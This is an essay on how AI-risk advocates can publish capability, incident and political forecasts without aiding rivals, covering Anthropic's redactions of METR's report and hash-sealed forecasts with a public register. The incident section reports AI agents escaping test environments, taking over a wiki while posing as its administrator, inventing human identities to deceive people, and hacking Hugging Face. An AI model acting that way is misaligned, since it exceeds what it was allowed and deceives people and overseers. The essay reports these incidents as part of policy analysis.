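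Warnings may also have drawn talented people into AI. The same commenter complained that the leaders of the race were all "AI Safety companies". Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in tech, and now runs one of the leading developers. But he is only one example, and nobody knows whether he would have stayed away without the warnings. A forecast that AI will pass some benchmark by June seems unlikely to change many careers.

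Rivals could also learn from a forecast which approach works and save months of failed experiments. Kokotajlo's 2021 post came fairly close to revealing such an approach when it described AI agents, but a rival who followed it would have wasted some effort training models to play games.

The leading developers can learn little from outsiders about their own trends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw at Anthropic, which included the company's forecasts of a future model's metrics. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3 times this year. A smaller company without such data might learn more from a good public forecast.

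There is better evidence that forecasts reach governments, though not that they change policy. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up under the power of Chinese-controlled AI.

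One critic of AI 2027 took this answer as a sign that the scenario had failed. The critic argued that the thriller about China distracted readers from the argument about safety. Chinese AI is always misaligned in the story, while American AI might not be, so readers learn that winning the race and staying safe require the same things. In one ending, the US government shuts down OpenBrain's American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power, which the critic compared to a business plan for OpenAI.

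Defenders replied that American officials had seen China as the main rival for over a decade before AI 2027, and that getting a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable was a success for any piece of writing. AI 2027 had also said in a footnote that its writers hoped the events it described wouldn't happen. The critic seems right that much of the story is about the race. But Vance's answer can't show what effect that focus had, because nobody knows what he would have said without reading it.

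A government that believes it is in an AI race can still adopt safety rules without losing much ground. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's argument that the US has about ten times as much computing power as China, while safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If a 2% higher cost meant 2% less training, a tenfold lead would shrink to about 9.8-fold. Alexander considers export controls on chips far more important. An advocate who forecasts rapid progress could publish figures like these alongside the forecast, so that readers alarmed about China don't conclude that safety rules would sacrifice the US lead.

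### The charge that danger is itself hype

Some critics think AI companies warn about their products mainly to sell them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this charge. Warnings could make the products sound powerful, distract people from smaller harms such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to let only a few large companies build AI.

He rejects all three, partly because people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. In 2017, when Amodei was an OpenAI employee and long before he had his own company to promote, he said on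 a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead.

This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and some critics agree. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that company insiders believe what they are saying, but that this doesn't mean anyone else should. But Marcus objects to the effects of forecasts, and a sincere forecast can attract as much money as a cynical one.

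The companies' own behaviour can support either view. In September, Amodei warned that AI might be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and called for slower progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found his proposals fairly weak and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. But a reputation for dangerous products can also hurt a company. Masnick, Moody and colleagues (2026) report on the technology site Techdirt that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, and the company had to shut off access to them. The immediate cause was a way around the models' safeguards that Amazon had reported, so the earlier warnings may have had little to do with it. Masnick and colleagues thought those warnings were probably somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution.

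People who accuse others of hype can have motives too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that safety worries are a "psyop". Johnston acknowledges that many groups warning about AI are also well funded. People can find out whether a particular forecast is accurate by scoring it, but not by looking at either side's funding.

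### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

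Anthropic seems to worry less about evidence of danger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the risk of models behaving dangerously when much is at stake. Anthropic could have vetoed this October review for METR but redacted nothing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the October reviewers saw only an internal risk report, whereas METR's November team also saw training data and interviewed staff.

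The redactions make it much harder for outsiders to settle a forecast. Suppose someone had predicted that by October 2026 Anthropic would be progressing at least twice as fast as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's main public analysis put the speedup at 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A judge couldn't settle the forecast from the public numbers and would have to take METR's word. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

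Public summaries can also hide how close a result was. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A forecast of a twofold speed-up by August would have looked clearly wrong to someone who had read only the public version, but almost right to someone who had read the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from the models to be low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

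Outsiders also can't see what might stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. British MPs have already asked for it. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused the request on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that the company could show MPs the material in confidence without publishing it, and asked for a copy by December 11.

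White's letter described the redacted information as commercially sensitive and likely to speed up other developers. Withholding it serves both commercial and safety purposes, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have withheld for safety alone. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent. Anthropic's redactions give that complaint some support, even if they were justified.

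Anthropic let METR publish the headline result, which changed many people's forecasts. If the company thought that was safe to release, an outside advocate has little reason to withhold a forecast that only extends a public trend. Anyone with inside knowledge has a much stronger reason to withhold. Before publishing, a forecaster can ask whether a rival company would learn anything it couldn't work out from public data.

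### Forecasting incidents and company conduct

A forecast that AI systems will escape their developers' control is a poor advertisement for those developers. Moody (2026), also at Techdirt, counted three major incidents by early September in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, sometimes posing as an administrator. In another, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to deceive people. Moody dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it makes software sound human. The phrase would also be useless in resolution criteria, which should describe what the agent did.

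Companies may report incidents late, which makes these forecasts harder to settle. The agents were posing as the wiki's administrator by May 26, and OpenAI had apparently known for months when the public learned of it in early September. A forecast that nothing like this would happen by the end of June would have looked correct all summer. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the UK's AI minister in September to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

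Late reports also affect how much can be inferred from a quiet period. Suppose a warner expects an average of three major incidents every six months and a critic expects one a year. If incidents happen at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ʳ, where r is the average number expected in the period. For the warner, the chance over six months is 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%. If the public hears about only half of the incidents in time, the average number of reports halves.

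| Incidents reported in time | Warner's chance of a report | Critic's chance of a report | If there is a report | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 39% | 2.4 to 1 for the warner | 12 to 1 for the critic |
| Half | 78% | 22% | 3.5 to 1 for the warner | 3.5 to 1 for the critic |

Six months without a reported incident would be strong evidence for the critic if every incident were reported, but much weaker evidence if half were missing. A forecaster should therefore predict public reports rather than incidents, and say whether an incident that comes to light after the deadline counts.

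Forecasts about what companies will do are often easier to settle. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. An advocate could give a probability that it will submit the next one without teaching rivals anything about how to build AI. The company might then submit the model to avoid embarrassment, which could make the forecast look worse but would probably please the advocate.

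### Forecasting politics

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that advocates have predicted AI fairly well but used their predictions poorly. His post *Powerless Predictions*, published about a month after AI 2027, lists political changes that the safety campaigns of 2023 did not anticipate. As AI became more useful to the economy, governments lost interest in restricting it, and France caused the international safety summits to fail. Advocates had allied closely with political parties, and the next US administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. Rules based on computing power became less precise as technology changed, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Advocates also lost credibility by exaggerating near-term harms, because they overlooked companies' own reasons to prevent misuse.

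These failures are easier to see in hindsight, and Leicht doesn't show that anyone forecast them at the time. Political predictions have also been less reliable than technical ones. He answers that advocates need only a slightly clearer view than other people in a confused policy debate. That seems plausible for questions closely tied to AI progress, but less so for elections or legislative votes, where party staff know more than advocates do.

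Leicht wants each organisation to prepare for one specific future. A group that expects job losses before other serious harms would build ties with unions and draft policies for displaced workers, so that people would already trust it on job losses when the issue became urgent. If the group guessed wrong, it could become almost irrelevant. Leicht accepts that risk because other groups would have prepared for different futures.

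An organisation can do this without publishing any capability forecast. But outsiders can't score a strategy, so the organisation should also publish a few political forecasts with probabilities. For example, it could give a 25% chance that, by the end of 2027, the UK government will introduce a bill requiring AI companies to report when agents escape their test environments. Such forecasts can affect politics too, since an advocate who gives a bill little chance may discourage its supporters.

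### Leaving out the method or briefing officials privately

Advocates who need to forecast capabilities can predict what AI will do without explaining how developers will achieve it. For example, the forecast "By the end of 2027, a company will report that an AI system completed a month-long research project without human help" can be scored as it stands. Most of the risk of helping a rival comes from naming the training method that would make this possible.

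Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast would also make the forecast more informative. Kokotajlo published his reasoning about AI agents, so people know that he was right partly for the wrong reason. If he had predicted only that agents would arrive, his record would look better than it should. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing the predicted outcome now and the method later.

Another option is to brief officials privately, which is essentially what Byrne asked Anthropic to do. Officials can question the evidence, while investors and rival companies don't see it. But a private briefing doesn't stop governments from feeling they are in a race. It may even strengthen that feeling, because officials hear an alarming secret with no critic there to dispute it. The advocate also has no public record to prove later that they gave the warning.

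### Sealing a forecast

A sealed forecast lets forecasters withhold a prediction now and prove later that they made it. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 function gives 64 characters, however long the text is. Anyone can calculate the hash from the text, but nobody has published a practical way to work backwards or to find two texts with the same hash. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

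To seal a forecast, its author should:

1. Write out the whole forecast, including the probability, the resolution criteria and the author's name.
2. Add a long string of random characters at the end. Without it, someone who guessed the wording could try every likely version. With 99 probabilities, 24 deadlines and ten thresholds there are only 23,760, which a laptop could check in under a second.
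3. Calculate the hash and publish it somewhere that shows the date and that the author can't edit, such as a public archive or a newspaper.
4. Keep the exact file, because one extra space would change the hash.
5. Publish the file on a date announced in advance, so that anyone can calculate the hash and compare.

This proves that the text existed on the earlier date, but not that it was the only one. A cheat could choose ten yes-or-no questions and seal a separate file for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Exactly one file will be right about everything. The cheat could then reveal only that file and claim ten correct forecasts out of ten without knowing anything about AI.

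A numbered public register prevents this. Each forecaster has one list, and every sealed forecast on it gets the next number, a general subject and an opening date. A forecast that its author doesn't open on time gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. An invented register might look like this in January 2028.

| Number | Sealed | Subject | Opening date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 5, 2027 | A benchmark score | July 1, 2027 | Gave 80%, and it happened: 0.04 |
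| 2 | January 5, 2027 | A training method | December 31, 2028 | Still sealed |
| 3 | February 2, 2027 | An AI company's revenue | December 31, 2027 | Not opened: 1.00 |

Someone who seals ten forecasts, opens six with an average score of 0.08 and hides the other four would get

(6 × 0.08 + 4 × 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The cheat with 1,024 files would have a score of almost 1, and readers would see all 1,024 entries anyway.

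Someone could still keep two registers under different names. An independent organisation, such as a forecasting website, should therefore run the register and check people's identities. Each sealed text should also include its entry number, so that a file from anywhere else earns no credit.

A sealed forecast can't serve as a warning until its author opens it. Critics also can't object to its wording or give their own probabilities beforehand, so even a correct forecast may not show whose view was better. The forecaster can partly fix this by showing the text in confidence to one respected critic before sealing it, so that the critic can check the resolution criteria and add their own probability.
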